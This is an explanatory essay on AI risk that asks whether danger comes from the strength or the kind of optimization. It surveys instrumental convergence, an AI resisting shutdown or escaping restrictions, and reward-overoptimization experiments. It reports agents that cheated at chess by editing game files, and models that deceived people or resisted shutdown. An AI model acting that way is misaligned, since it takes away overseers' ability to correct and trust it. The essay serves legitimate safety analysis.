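# Does the danger of an AI system depend on how much it optimizes or on what kind of optimization it does?

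## What do "how much" and "what kind" of optimization mean?

In artificial intelligence (AI) research, optimization means selecting or steering towards outcomes that rank high by some standard and would be rare by chance. A chess program optimizes when it searches through possible moves for one that leads to a win. Training a neural network is also optimization, because an algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers until its outputs score well. Many arguments that advanced AI could endanger people start from this idea. Some people argue that any sufficiently strong optimization is dangerous, whatever it aims at. Others argue that the danger depends on how much of the world a system can model and act on, and on how far ahead it plans. On this view, even a very strong optimizer could be harmless if the part of the world it can model and act on is small enough.

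Chess suggests that an AI system's danger does not simply depend on how strong it is at its task. The best chess programs have been too strong for any human player for about two decades, and there is no record of one hurting anyone in order to win. General-purpose language models, which learn from huge amounts of text, play weaker chess. But they can also write code and use the internet, and some of them, when given the task of winning a chess game, have cheated by tampering with the game's files.

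### Counting optimization in bits

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, proposed a way to put a number on the strength of an optimizer in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). List the possible outcomes and rank them by the optimizer's own standard. Count how many are at least as good as the one it reached, and compare that count with the total. A logarithm turns the comparison into bits:

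optimization power = log₂ (all outcomes ÷ outcomes at least as good as the one reached)

If eight outcomes are equally likely, reaching the best one takes log₂ 8, or 3 bits, of optimization, because only one of the eight is that good. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) works through the second-best outcome of eight, which takes 2 bits because two of the eight are at least that good. The worst outcome takes 0 bits because any outcome would have matched it. Each extra bit halves the set of outcomes that would have done as well. A result that one random draw in a million would match takes about 20 bits, and one in a trillion takes about 40.

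When the outcomes are not equally likely, each one must be weighted by its probability without the optimizer. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* describes this baseline as what we would expect if we did nothing or took some default action. The choice of baseline matters because reaching the best of the eight outcomes is worth only 1 bit if it would have happened half the time anyway. Yudkowsky accepted that nobody can calculate the exact figure for most real problems, and offered it as an ideal for judging cruder measures.

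The count also leaves out effort. One reader objected in the comments that the formula doesn't include the number of trials, and a later commenter distinguished power, which shows in the outcome, from effort, which depends on the search method. The two can grow at very different rates. Someone who draws outcomes at random and keeps the best one gains only about one more bit each time they double the number of draws. When an experiment reports "more optimization", the experimenters have usually increased effort, such as training time, search depth or the number of attempts.

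A bigger problem with using bits to measure danger is that they don't measure the stakes. Suppose a room's temperature would otherwise be equally likely to fall anywhere in a 32-degree range, and a thermostat keeps it within a one-degree band. The thermostat has done 5 bits of optimization. If each hour's temperature were independent of the last, this would add up to 120 bits over a day (in a real room it isn't independent, so the true figure is lower). In an example from Yudkowsky's own post, a single switch in an unknown position decides whether the world survives, and setting it correctly takes only 1 bit.

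The same arithmetic applies to a chess program, which accumulates more bits of optimization with every game it wins while the stakes stay the same. A thermostat is a weaker example because it arguably shouldn't be called an optimizer. Yudkowsky held that talk of optimization is useful only where no simpler mechanical description is adequate, and a thermostat has a very simple one.

### Breadth was in the definition from the start

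Yudkowsky's definition of intelligence includes more than bits of optimization. The last point of *Measuring Optimization Power* defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", and in a reply to a reader he declined to equate it with a number of bits in an arbitrary domain. "Efficient" means that the resources used count against the result. "Cross-domain" means that the system can find a route to its goal through kinds of situations it was not specifically built for. He illustrated this with the 1997 match between the world chess champion Garry Kasparov and IBM's Deep Blue. Kasparov lost, but if the rules had allowed any means of winning, he could have kicked the computer off the table. That would have taken very little optimization compared with the hundreds of millions of positions that Deep Blue examined each second, and Deep Blue could not have foreseen it or responded.

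Other definitions of intelligence differ on this point. *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008), a later post in the same series, quotes several from AI researchers. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define intelligence as an "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum define it as the power to rapidly find an adequate solution in what looks like an immense search space, with no mention of range. A modern chess program easily meets the second definition but not the first. So two people can agree that "more intelligent systems are more dangerous" when one means stronger search and the other means competence in more environments.

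### The features that make up the kind

Five features are enough to describe what kind of optimizer a system is. Its target is the standard by which it ranks outcomes. Its domain is the set of situations and actions it searches over or was trained on. Its world model is the representation of its surroundings that it uses to predict consequences, and the model's scope is how much of the real world it covers. Its horizon is how far into the future consequences still influence its choices. Its affordances are the actions it can take once deployed. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates affordances with the example of a person with locked-in syndrome, who may be very intelligent but cannot act on the world.

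The table below compares a thermostat and a chess program with a general agent. An agent chooses and carries out a series of actions to reach a goal, adjusting to what happens. A general agent can do this in many domains. Today it is usually a language model with software tools.

| Feature | Thermostat | Chess program | General agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | The set temperature | Winning the game | Completing the task a user sets |
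| Domain | Heating one room | Chess positions and legal moves | Most work that people do on a computer |
| World model | The current reading | The rules of chess and the value of positions | People, software, institutions and, to some extent, itself |
| Horizon | None; it reacts to the present | Up to the end of the game | Hours of work, sometimes longer |
| Affordances | Heater on or off | Playing a legal move | Running code, using the internet, sending messages |

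The target does not always distinguish these systems. If a user tells a general agent to win a game of chess, it has the same target as the chess program. The two still differ in every row below the first. The agent can represent the computer on which the game runs, and it may be able to change files there.

The features also depend on one another. A chess program may look dozens of moves ahead, but every consequence it evaluates is a position on the board. A long horizon covers only the parts of the real world that the system models. Affordances also depend on the world model. Bengio and colleagues point out that even a system confined to an isolated computer can affect the world through the people who operate it, and that internet access widens its influence considerably. A system could hardly use its operators on purpose if it had no representation of people, but one that models people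 well could influence them through the answers they read.

Bengio and colleagues describe agency, the ability to pursue goals autonomously, as a combination of affordances, intelligence and goal-directedness. A system is goal-directed if it favours some outcomes over others. A chess program is goal-directed because it favours winning over losing, while a classifier that only estimates the probability of each label is not. Their description therefore includes both the strength of optimization, through intelligence (how well a system reasons and how much it knows), and the kind, through goal-directedness.

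### Three dangers that need separate answers

Arguments about dangerous optimization often move between three harms. One is loss of control, where a system acts against people's interests because doing so helps it reach its goal. Bengio and colleagues, who are mostly concerned with this harm, argue that staying switched on and controlling its surroundings would help an agent achieve almost any goal, so it could come to pursue both even if its original goal looked harmless. To do this, the system must represent something like the off switch and have some way to protect it.

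Proxy failure can occur even in a system that has no plan and no model of its own situation. Developers can rarely write down exactly what people want, so they optimize a measurable stand-in, called a proxy. A video site might rank videos by watch time, assuming that people watch what they value. That assumption may hold well enough under mild selection, but as selection gets stronger, more of the top videos are ones that hold attention for some other reason. Researchers call this pattern Goodhart's law: a measure becomes less reliable once people optimize for it.

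Proxy failure can also lead to loss of control, which is partly why the two are conflated. Bengio and colleagues warn that a small ambiguity in a safety instruction could grow into a serious failure when an agent uses a lot of computing power to plan. But such a failure also requires an agent that makes plans about the world and can carry them out.

In misuse, the system does what a user with harmful intentions wants. Restricting the system's agency does not solve this. Bengio and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain observations and answer questions without pursuing goals of its own, but they acknowledge that someone could still use it to design biological weapons or write propaganda for particular groups of voters. A person supplies the intentions and most of the means of acting on them, and the system may only need to be good at one narrow thing.

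### The quantity view and the kind view

On the quantity view, danger grows with the strength of optimization, whatever its target. In the view's strong form, any optimizer becomes dangerous beyond some level of strength, however narrow its domain. A well-known thought experiment in support of this involves a robot whose only goal is to win at chess, and which resists being switched off because it could then win no more games. Real chess programs, which are strong but harmless, count against the strong form. Its defenders can reply that these programs are still below the dangerous level, but unless they say roughly where that level is, no harmless system could count as evidence against them.

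The weak form of the quantity view holds only that, among systems of the same kind, more optimization brings more danger. This version is easier to test, because a researcher can increase one system's training or search, keep everything else the same, and see whether the harm increases.

On the kind view, danger depends on a system's domain, world model, horizon and affordances, not only on how strongly it optimizes. The strong form of this view is that a system sufficiently limited in these respects will not escape people's control, however strongly it optimizes. *Domain-limited optimization* expresses a similar hope by comparing such systems to electricity. The energy in a power line could do great damage outside the wire, yet people live safely beside it because engineers understand the physics well enough to keep it in. The strong form likewise assumes that someone can know the limits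 will hold, which is much harder to establish for trained neural networks than for copper and insulation. A narrow system that broke out of its domain in pursuit of its target would be direct evidence against the strong form.

In the weak form of the kind view, strength matters, but the kind of optimization determines how much it affects danger. The same increase in strength might add almost no danger to a chess program and a lot to a general agent. Testing this requires comparing systems of similar strength that differ in breadth, horizon or affordances, which is difficult because bits of optimization in one domain do not translate easily into bits in another.

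Bengio and colleagues come close to the strong kind view without quite adopting it. They claim that loss of control requires affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence together, and that removing any one of these would prevent most forms of it. They also recommend making systems safer by narrowing their knowledge, limiting their possible actions and shortening their planning. But they accept that narrowness cannot remove the risk entirely, and they expect loss of control to become more likely and more severe as developers put more computing power into agents. This last expectation is the weak quantity view applied to one kind of system.

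The two weak forms are compatible, but the strong forms conflict over cases such as a chess program of unlimited strength that can act only on the board. The strong "how much" view implies that this program eventually becomes dangerous, while the strong "what kind" view implies that it never does. Even if the strong "what kind" view were right about the program, the conclusion would apply only to loss of control. A narrow domain may limit how far the damage from a bad proxy spreads, but it does not improve the proxy, and a system that is very good at one branch of chemistry may be enough for someone who wants a weapon.

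## Why might strong optimization be dangerous whatever its target?

### A robot that only plays chess

The best-known argument for the strong quantity view comes from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2008), who argued that, without special precautions, a chess robot would resist being switched off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. He meant this as a claim about advanced AI in general. In a conference talk published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he said he didn't care what a system's goal was, or whether it ran on neural networks or some other design.

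He gave a fuller version in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), where the robot's goal is to win as many games as possible against good players. The argument has four premises:

1. The robot picks whichever action it expects to bring the most wins.
2. If someone switches it off, it wins no more games.
3. It can foresee that someone might switch it off, and it has some way to prevent this.
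4. Nothing in its goal counts harm to people as a cost.

Suppose a chess-playing robot expects to win 1,000 more games if it keeps running, but believes there is a 50% chance it will be shut down before it plays any of them. It then expects 500 wins. An action that cuts the chance of a shutdown to 10% raises this to 900, so the action is worth taking even if it uses up the time for 300 games. If the robot believes that its operator will keep trying to shut it down, the best action may be to stop the operator permanently. Omohundro applied the same reasoning to computing power and money, which would help the robot play better. It could get them by breaking into computers and robbing banks. It would also resist a programmer who wanted it to play checkers as well, since that would leave less time for chess.

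Omohundro supports premise 1, that the robot maximizes expected wins, with an argument from economics. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could travel in circles forever, paying for each trip without ending up better off. According to the expected utility theorem, an agent that avoids all such traps must behave as if it gives every outcome a score and maximizes the average score it expects. Omohundro thought that self-improving systems would find and remove their own weaknesses of this kind. But the theorem leaves the outcomes unspecified, so a chess program could satisfy it while scoring only positions on a board.

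The argument therefore depends heavily on premise 3, that the robot can foresee a shutdown and act to prevent it, which Omohundro mostly took for granted. He argued in the talk that an intelligent system would treat any barrier as a problem to solve. This is plausible for a system that can represent the barrier, but critics object that real chess programs search only over chess moves. By a "drive" Omohundro meant a tendency that a system will act on unless something explicitly counteracts it, so he didn't claim that the bad behaviour was unavoidable. He recommended building cooperative goals into AI systems and creating laws to restrain them.

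### Almost any goal, the same means

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argued that a system much more intelligent than the chess robot might still not realize that people matter, and that even a very modest goal might not keep developers safe.

According to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal pursued for its own sake. By intelligence, Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. A system could be very skilled at these and use that skill only to calculate the digits of pi. The thesis could hold even if there are moral truths, because a system might reason very well about means and still lack what it needs to grasp those truths or care about them. The thesis is only about which systems are possible, and Bostrom points out that it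 doesn't imply that giving an AI system a particular goal is easy.

The instrumental convergence thesis concerns intermediate goals. Some of these would help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom discusses five: staying in existence, keeping the same final goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. Together, the two theses support an argument that can be set out like this:

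1. A system can be extremely intelligent whatever its final goal is.
2. For almost any final goal, it helps to have more resources and fewer threats.
3. The more intelligent an agent is, the more likely it is to notice this and the better it can act on it.
4. People are made of usable matter, depend on resources that the agent could use, and might try to stop it.

On this argument, a sufficiently intelligent agent will, in many situations, have a reason to act against people even if its goal has nothing to do with them. A common example, which *Instrumental convergence* (2020) repeats, is a computer whose only goal is to settle the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture about prime numbers. It might try to turn the whole Earth into a giant computer to finish the calculation.

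Giving an agent a goal with a clear end point may not prevent this. Bostrom's example is an agent whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check that there are 32 and that they meet the specification, then check again. Each check would add less than the one before, but the agent would continue as long as no other action had a higher expected value. The example therefore assumes that the agent places no value on stopping or on anything the extra checks use up.

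Bostrom's other qualifications matter more for whether strength alone creates danger, because they make the thesis depend on an agent's situation as well as its intelligence. An agent may find that gathering resources isn't worth the effort if they are hard to obtain or to turn into something useful. It may also have little to gain from expanding if its rivals are equally powerful. The machine in the Riemann example has to be able to build computers or persuade someone else to build them. A program that can only write lines of proof could have the same goal but be unable to do either.

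In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares called Omohundro's and Bostrom's arguments intuitively compelling but primarily philosophical. Researchers have since proved theorems about when optimal agents seek power.

### The danger in the search

The chess robot and the pi calculator are both agents that carry out their own plans. Eliezer Yudkowsky and John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, have argued that building a system that only proposes plans, and letting people decide which to use, helps much less than it seems to, because the danger comes from searching for plans that work.

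*What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* gives Wentworth's version in a paraphrased and partly fictionalized conversation. The example is an "oracle", a system that answers questions without acting, and the question is how to cure cancer. The argument runs:

1. The task is so hard that very few of all possible plans would work.
2. Most of the plans that would work involve gaining resources and power, because these help with almost anything difficult.
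3. Human values are complicated, so most ways of gaining power conflict with them.
4. A search that ranks plans only by how likely they are to work does nothing to avoid those conflicts.

If these premises hold, carrying out the oracle's plan will probably harm people. None of the premises is about an agent with its own goal.

Inspecting the plans might not be enough, because safe ones could be very rare. Suppose that one possible plan in 2³⁰ (about a billion) would cure cancer, and that only one in 2²⁰ (about a million) of those working plans would avoid serious harm. Finding a plan that works would then take 30 bits of optimization, and finding one that also avoids serious harm would take 50. Ranking plans by their chance of success supplies only the first 30 bits. Someone who drew working plans at random and checked each one would have to reject about a million on average before approving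 one, and would have to recognize every harmful plan among them.

But those fractions are made up, and nobody knows the real ones. For some tasks, most working plans may be safe. The argument also assumes that the oracle picks at random from the plans that work, which no real system does. Training selects a system that produces plans, and that system may be much more likely to suggest familiar ones, such as running more clinical trials. Supporters of the argument reply that which plans work also affects which systems do well in training. This is reasonable, but it turns a claim about counting plans into a claim about what training produces, which is an empirical question.

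Yudkowsky made a related case to Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, in written conversations in 2021. Ngo suggested that AI systems might come to understand the world much better than people do while being much less inclined to pursue goals in it. He pointed out that evolution shaped humans to survive and compete for power, whereas developers can train a neural network on mathematics or science. Yudkowsky answered that the two abilities have more in common than they appear to. He said nobody could build a system that was excellent at driving red cars but couldn't drive blue ones, because almost everything it learned about driving red cars would also apply to blue ones. He thought that very hard research and taking over the world overlap in a similar way, since both require a search for actions whose predicted results score highly. Ngo agreed that the tasks overlap, but doubted that they overlap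 so much that the first AI systems capable of very useful research would also be dangerous.

### A text predictor that writes an agent

In a thought experiment from 2022, a developer has a language model that only predicts text and has no aims of its own. The developer asks it how to get a lot of paperclips, and its answer is to buy them online. When the developer asks for more creative ideas, the model writes a short program that prompts the language model for a list of strategies, prompts it again for code to carry out each one, and then runs the code.

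The developer in the story reads the program and decides not to run it. The story then describes what might have happened otherwise. Many copies of the program start, and each sends further questions to the model. Some of them work out that they are parts of a larger, poorly coordinated effort, and one branch begins to record what the others have done. Eventually the whole collection behaves like an agent that ruthlessly pursues paperclips. The model never had this goal. It wrote the program because the program was an effective answer to the question, and agents are effective tools for getting things done. The story is meant to show that the danger lies in being extremely good at general tasks, and that an agent is merely the means by which that ability does damage.

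One critic of the post rejected the idea that agency and optimization power are independent. The critic wrote that this is clearly false on any reasonable definition of the two terms, and that it appears to make sense only at a level of abstraction too high to be useful. The story partly supports this criticism. The model does nothing to the supply of paperclips while it is only printing text. The strong optimization begins when someone runs the program, and by then there is an agent, made up of the program and the many copies of the model it calls.

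So the thought experiment is better evidence that one careless step can turn a system without goals into a dangerous agent than that optimization is dangerous without agency. It also depends on the model having broad knowledge. A model trained only on records of chess games would not know about shell scripts or online shops, however well it predicted the next move.

### Goals pursued to the extreme

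In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) give perhaps the most careful statement of the strong quantity view. Their "Extinction-level Goodhart's Law" says that almost any goal people could specify would lead to human extinction if a system pursued it to the extreme. They take no position on whether the law is true. They distinguish it from a quantitative version, which would estimate how much optimization it takes to cause a disaster. The version they study covers only what happens as optimization increases without bound, a limit that real systems may never approach.

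They break a typical argument for this law into four premises:

1. Any attempt to specify what people value will be imperfect, because ideas like "happiness" and "being alive" are hard to define in terms of physics.
2. An imperfect goal gives a system reason to disrupt its environment, because it can take apart almost anything for resources.
3. Enough disruption would kill everyone, since people depend on their bodies and their environment.
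4. Restrictions on what the system can do will fail if it is powerful enough.

To illustrate the claim that restrictions will fail, Kovarik and colleagues imagine a powerful robot whose owners draw a chalk circle around it and tell it to stay inside. The robot could erase the chalk, persuade a person to act for it, or send a copy of its code to a nearby computer. It might also discover a method its owners had never thought of, such as "hacking" human minds.

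They then ask what a formal model would need in order to test this argument, and arrive at five necessary conditions:

| Condition | Kovarik and colleagues' reasoning |
|---|---|
| The modeller tried to make it reasonably accurate | Conclusions from an arbitrary toy world would not carry over to the real one |
| Things that matter to people are not basic building blocks | If an action is simply labelled "harm", specifying values is too easy |
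| The system can change or dismantle almost anything | Otherwise it has little reason to disrupt its surroundings |
| Some outcomes represent human extinction | Otherwise the predicted result cannot occur |
| The system has at least one realistic way round restrictions | This could be other agents it can influence, copies of itself, restrictions that exist inside the environment, or effects its designers didn't foresee |

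A rigorous proof would also require experts to work out the near-optimal strategy for each goal in the model. Kovarik and colleagues treat this requirement separately because a model that is too complex to solve could still be useful for experiments. But each of the five conditions makes a model more complex and so harder to solve. Experiments on the real world would avoid this problem, but they might require people to build the kind of system that would be dangerous if the law is true. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that current scientific methods may be unable to detect the danger, if it exists.

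Chess doesn't meet most of these conditions. A chess piece has no parts to take apart, and no position on the board represents human extinction. A defender of the strong quantity view could therefore say that harmless chess programs are no evidence against this argument. But all the conditions except the demand for accuracy describe the environment in which a system optimizes and what it can do there. If the argument applies only where these conditions hold, it doesn't show that optimization is dangerous in every domain.

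### Which premise carries the weight

All of these arguments apply only if the optimizer, or whoever carries out its plans, can act in the wider world. In an example from a comment on *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, someone asks an oracle for the plan most likely to beat a grandmaster at chess. If plans can contain only chess moves, the best plan is to play well. If they can contain anything a person might do or say, a better plan might be to ask the grandmaster how his trip to Madrid went. He would realize that his opponent knows about his affair, and he would lose on purpose. The target and the strength of the search are the same in both cases, and only the set of allowed plans differs.

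Someone who holds the strong quantity view could answer that a strong enough system would escape a narrow set of actions. The fourth premise in Kovarik and colleagues' argument, that restrictions fail against a powerful enough agent, amounts to this. It is persuasive for the robot in the chalk circle, which can see the chalk, talk to people and walk. It is less persuasive for a search over legal chess moves, because no sequence of legal moves rewrites the computer's memory. A search a thousand times stronger would find better moves in the same set. The possible exception is an effect that the designers failed to foresee, such as a bug that some unusual position triggers. But if a program ranks only positions on the board, nothing in that ranking would steer the search toward such a bug or give it a higher score for triggering one.

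Yudkowsky himself made a similar concession to Ngo. He thought it possible, though not certain, that a system could prove a theorem somewhat beyond human reach without becoming dangerous, by combining many shallow patterns with a very deep search. He considered science riskier, because a scientist has to form hypotheses about the real world and plan experiments in it. He thought a safe theorem prover wouldn't save anyone, because he knew of no theorem whose proof would stop other people from building more dangerous systems. That objection is about whether such a system would be useful enough, so it leaves open that a very strong optimizer in pure mathematics could be safe.

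### Will powerful AI inevitably seek power?

The more recent dispute is about general systems, which can act in the wider world. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith summarizes one of its central arguments as saying that current training methods produce AI systems with a tangle of strange motives that happen to earn high scores in training, and that these motives lead to catastrophe once the systems become much more powerful or meet situations unlike those in training. Carlsmith sees a more general assumption behind this argument, that an AI system's values must be exactly right because extreme optimization of slightly wrong values would leave a world with almost nothing people care about.

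Carlsmith agrees that extreme optimization of slightly wrong long-term goals would be disastrous, and he thinks current methods would probably produce slightly wrong goals. But he argues that developers don't need to build systems that pursue long-term goals of their own. They could aim for systems that follow instructions and refuse to go rogue, roughly the way an honest person rejects stealing before calculating the consequences. A motive that rules out certain actions can be strange or imperfect and still work, as long as it holds in the dangerous situations the system actually meets. Carlsmith compares this to image classifiers, which make some mistakes no person would make but are still reliable enough for many uses.

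He also draws on the behaviour of AI systems up to the time he wrote. Some had deceived people or resisted shutdown, but mostly for reasons a person could understand, such as completing a task or acting on a value that developers had trained into them. He had not yet seen an especially worrying case of a system going rogue in pursuit of an alien long-term goal, though he warned that this could change quickly. He admits that his approach could fail because a system that refuses one forbidden action may find a similar one that its motives don't rule out. Developers also may not get a second chance if good behaviour in training fails to carry over to the first truly dangerous situation. He thinks it is "extremely dangerous" to rely on AI that is smarter than people and has alien motives to turn down chances for power.

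Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, wrote in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that people who consider disaster inevitable have mistaken a vague argument about incentives for a proof. The argument assumes that an AI model single-mindedly pursues one coherent goal, but Anthropic's researchers have found models to be much more psychologically complex. He still regards power-seeking as a real risk, but expects that if it arises, it will do so in less predictable ways.

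One reply to the essay defends the older argument by pointing out that competition for power and resources explains a great deal in economics, biology and computer security, none of which depends on the psychology of any AI model. The reply argues that if the models Amodei describes do not seek power, it is because they are not yet very powerful. This argument has the same problem as a danger threshold that nobody specifies. The reply would be stronger if it named a task that no system could do without seeking power.

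Another participant in the discussion offered a possible counterexample. A capable programming agent might understand that taking over the world would slightly improve its chances of finishing a piece of software. It would still just write the code if training had shaped it to do what good programmers do rather than to maximize the probability that the software gets written. The defender of the older argument allowed that developers might manage to build such an agent, but replied that someone else could probably build a more powerful one that does seek power, and with less effort. That reply depends on whether other developers would choose to build the more dangerous system and whether anyone could stop them, rather than on what optimization does by itself.

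## Does more optimization do more harm when the kind stays the same?

To test the weak quantity view, researchers have to increase only the amount of optimization and measure both the proxy and what people actually want. What people want is hard to measure, which is why researchers use a proxy.

### A model that stands in for people

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, got round this by using a second model in place of people. In a common method of training language models, people compare pairs of answers, a "reward model" learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and developers optimize the language model to score well on those predictions. Gao and colleagues had a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) judge the answers instead, and used its judgements to train smaller proxy reward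 models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They could then optimize against a proxy and check the gold score as often as they liked.

They optimized in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the one with the highest proxy score wins. Reinforcement learning instead changes the language model itself, so that high-scoring answers become more likely. To measure the amount of optimization they used the KL divergence, which expresses how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original model's. For best-of-n it has an exact formula:

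KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

Choosing the best of 4 answers gives a KL divergence of 1.39 − 0.75, or about 0.64 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Choosing the best of 1,000 gives 6.91 − 1.00, or about 5.9 nats. So generating 250 times as many answers increases the KL divergence only about ninefold.

With both methods the gold score first rose and then fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues found that these curves fitted the gain in gold score:

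best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

α and β depend on the proxy, and a larger β makes the curve turn down sooner. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance. The table shows best-of-n results for a made-up proxy with α = 1 and β = 0.25.

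| Answers to choose from | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.00 | 0 |

With this proxy, choosing from 60,000 answers is hardly better than choosing from 4. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data only up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000, which makes it more convincing than a curve fitted after seeing those results.

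One of their test questions was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 answers to choose from, "A sponge" had the highest proxy score, and its gold score was 0.48. With 100, the winner was a muddled sentence about a tornado, which had a much higher proxy score and a gold score of −0.34. With 30,000, it was a sentence about potholes, which had a gold score of 0.55. Single questions are noisier than averages, but the gold model evidently doesn't score riddles perfectly, since it rated the pothole sentence above "A sponge". Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment leaves out any gap between the labels and what people intend.

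### Why the true score falls

Random error in the proxy would not be enough to explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is an answer's true quality plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed with the same variance. When we select for a high proxy score, on average half of any gain in that score is a gain in true quality. True quality therefore keeps rising as selection gets stronger, although it lags further behind the proxy score.

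Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may reward length without limit, and strong selection will lead to answers far longer than anyone wants. This fits their finding that β shrank smoothly as they made the proxy larger. They also considered systems that actively manipulate the proxy, but thought their own models were too weak to do this, and warned that the curves might not hold for stronger ones.

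*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes the same problem by splitting the reward into two parts, one tracking whether an answer is acceptable and the other tracking some irrelevant feature. In a simple example from the paper, optimization lowers the share of acceptable answers even though the reward looked like a good predictor during training.

### How much optimization a proxy can take

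The same rise and fall occurs in some newer training methods that learn directly from people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning curve fits these methods too, using GPT-4's judgements as the measure of true quality. Correcting for the length of answers did not remove the problem and may have made it worse.

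The amount of data behind the proxy sets a limit on how much optimization is worth doing. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved an upper bound on the true gain in a simplified model:

gain ≤ σ √(2 × the smaller of K and ln(1 + 2pM))

Here σ is the spread of true quality among possible answers, K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. With 1,000 comparisons and p = 1, the logarithm is about 7.6, so optimizing beyond 7.6 nats does not raise the bound. Doubling the bound would take about 8 trillion comparisons and four times as much optimization.

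They then repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment on a larger scale, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak true score grew roughly as the square root of ln M, as the theory predicts. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted almost equally well, so the exact form is less certain than the general finding that more data helps slowly.

The bound alone implies only that the true score will level off. In the proof, the proxy's score for an answer is the answer's expected true quality given the comparisons. Optimizing harder against such a proxy can stop helping, but it cannot do harm on average. The true score falls only if the proxy overrates some answers relative to the evidence, as real reward models do.

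The larger of two language models did not overoptimize more in Gao and colleagues' experiment, which optimized models of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same proxy. The larger model started out better and so had less to gain, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same. They tested only these two sizes. They also found that reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so there was no single scale for the amount of optimization even in one narrow task.

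### Faulty rewards and sudden jumps

Capability mattered more when the system had to act over many steps. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine deliberately flawed rewards for four simulated tasks and trained neural networks of different sizes on each reward. The larger networks often earned more of the flawed reward and less of the true one.

| Task | Flawed rewards tested | True reward fell | Fell suddenly as networks grew |
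|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling self-driving cars in traffic | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Setting COVID restrictions | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Flying a plane in an Atari game | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Giving insulin to a diabetic patient | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In one of the traffic tasks, a network controlled cars joining a highway full of simulated human drivers. Pan and colleagues wanted short journeys but rewarded high average speed. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic a little. Networks above a certain size learned to stop on the ramp and never merge. This raised the average speed because the many cars already on the highway no longer had to brake, but the stopped cars never finished their journeys.

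A jump like this is harder to guard against than a smooth curve, because the results for smaller networks show no sign of it. Pan and colleagues tried to detect the bad behaviour automatically by comparing each network with a smaller one they trusted. Every detector they tried did little better than chance, or worse, on at least one task.

The flawed rewards were plausible, and in most cases they were positively correlated with the true rewards, even in the fully trained networks. But whether the result counts as harm sometimes depends on a debatable choice of true reward. In the insulin task, the larger networks reduced the patient's health risk, but the true reward fell because the treatment cost more. In the COVID task, the true reward fell because the network imposed restrictions before the public could see a reason for them.

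For four of the nine flawed rewards, the true reward did not drop as the networks grew, which counts against the idea that every proxy fails under enough optimization. But the amount of optimization could still have been too low. The Atari game gives some support for this, because training longer on a reward that gave too little weight to smooth flying first raised the true reward and then lowered it.

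Pan and colleagues also counted finer control over a car's acceleration and more frequent COVID testing as increases in optimization power. With these changes, the flawed reward stayed about the same while the true reward fell. But finer control changes what actions the system can take, and more frequent testing gives it better information about its surroundings, so these two results are evidence about the kind of optimization at least as much as the amount.

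### Optimization without limit

Experiments can only raise optimization so far, so several researchers have studied in theory what happens if it keeps rising. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) considers a machine whose goal includes only some of the things people care about. All of these things compete for limited resources. The paper proves that if the machine settles on a final state, everything the goal leaves out ends up at its lowest possible level, because until then the machine can take a little more from it to improve something the goal includes.

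In their example, modelled on a content feed, the designer values four things equally, and the squares of the four amounts cannot add up to more than 100. If the machine's goal includes only two of them, which start at 3 each, and the other two start at about 6.4, the total starts at 18.8. As the machine shifts resources towards the two in its goal, the total rises to 20, when all four stand at 5, and then falls. If no amount can go below zero, the total ends at 14.1, with the two in the goal at 7.07 and the others at zero.

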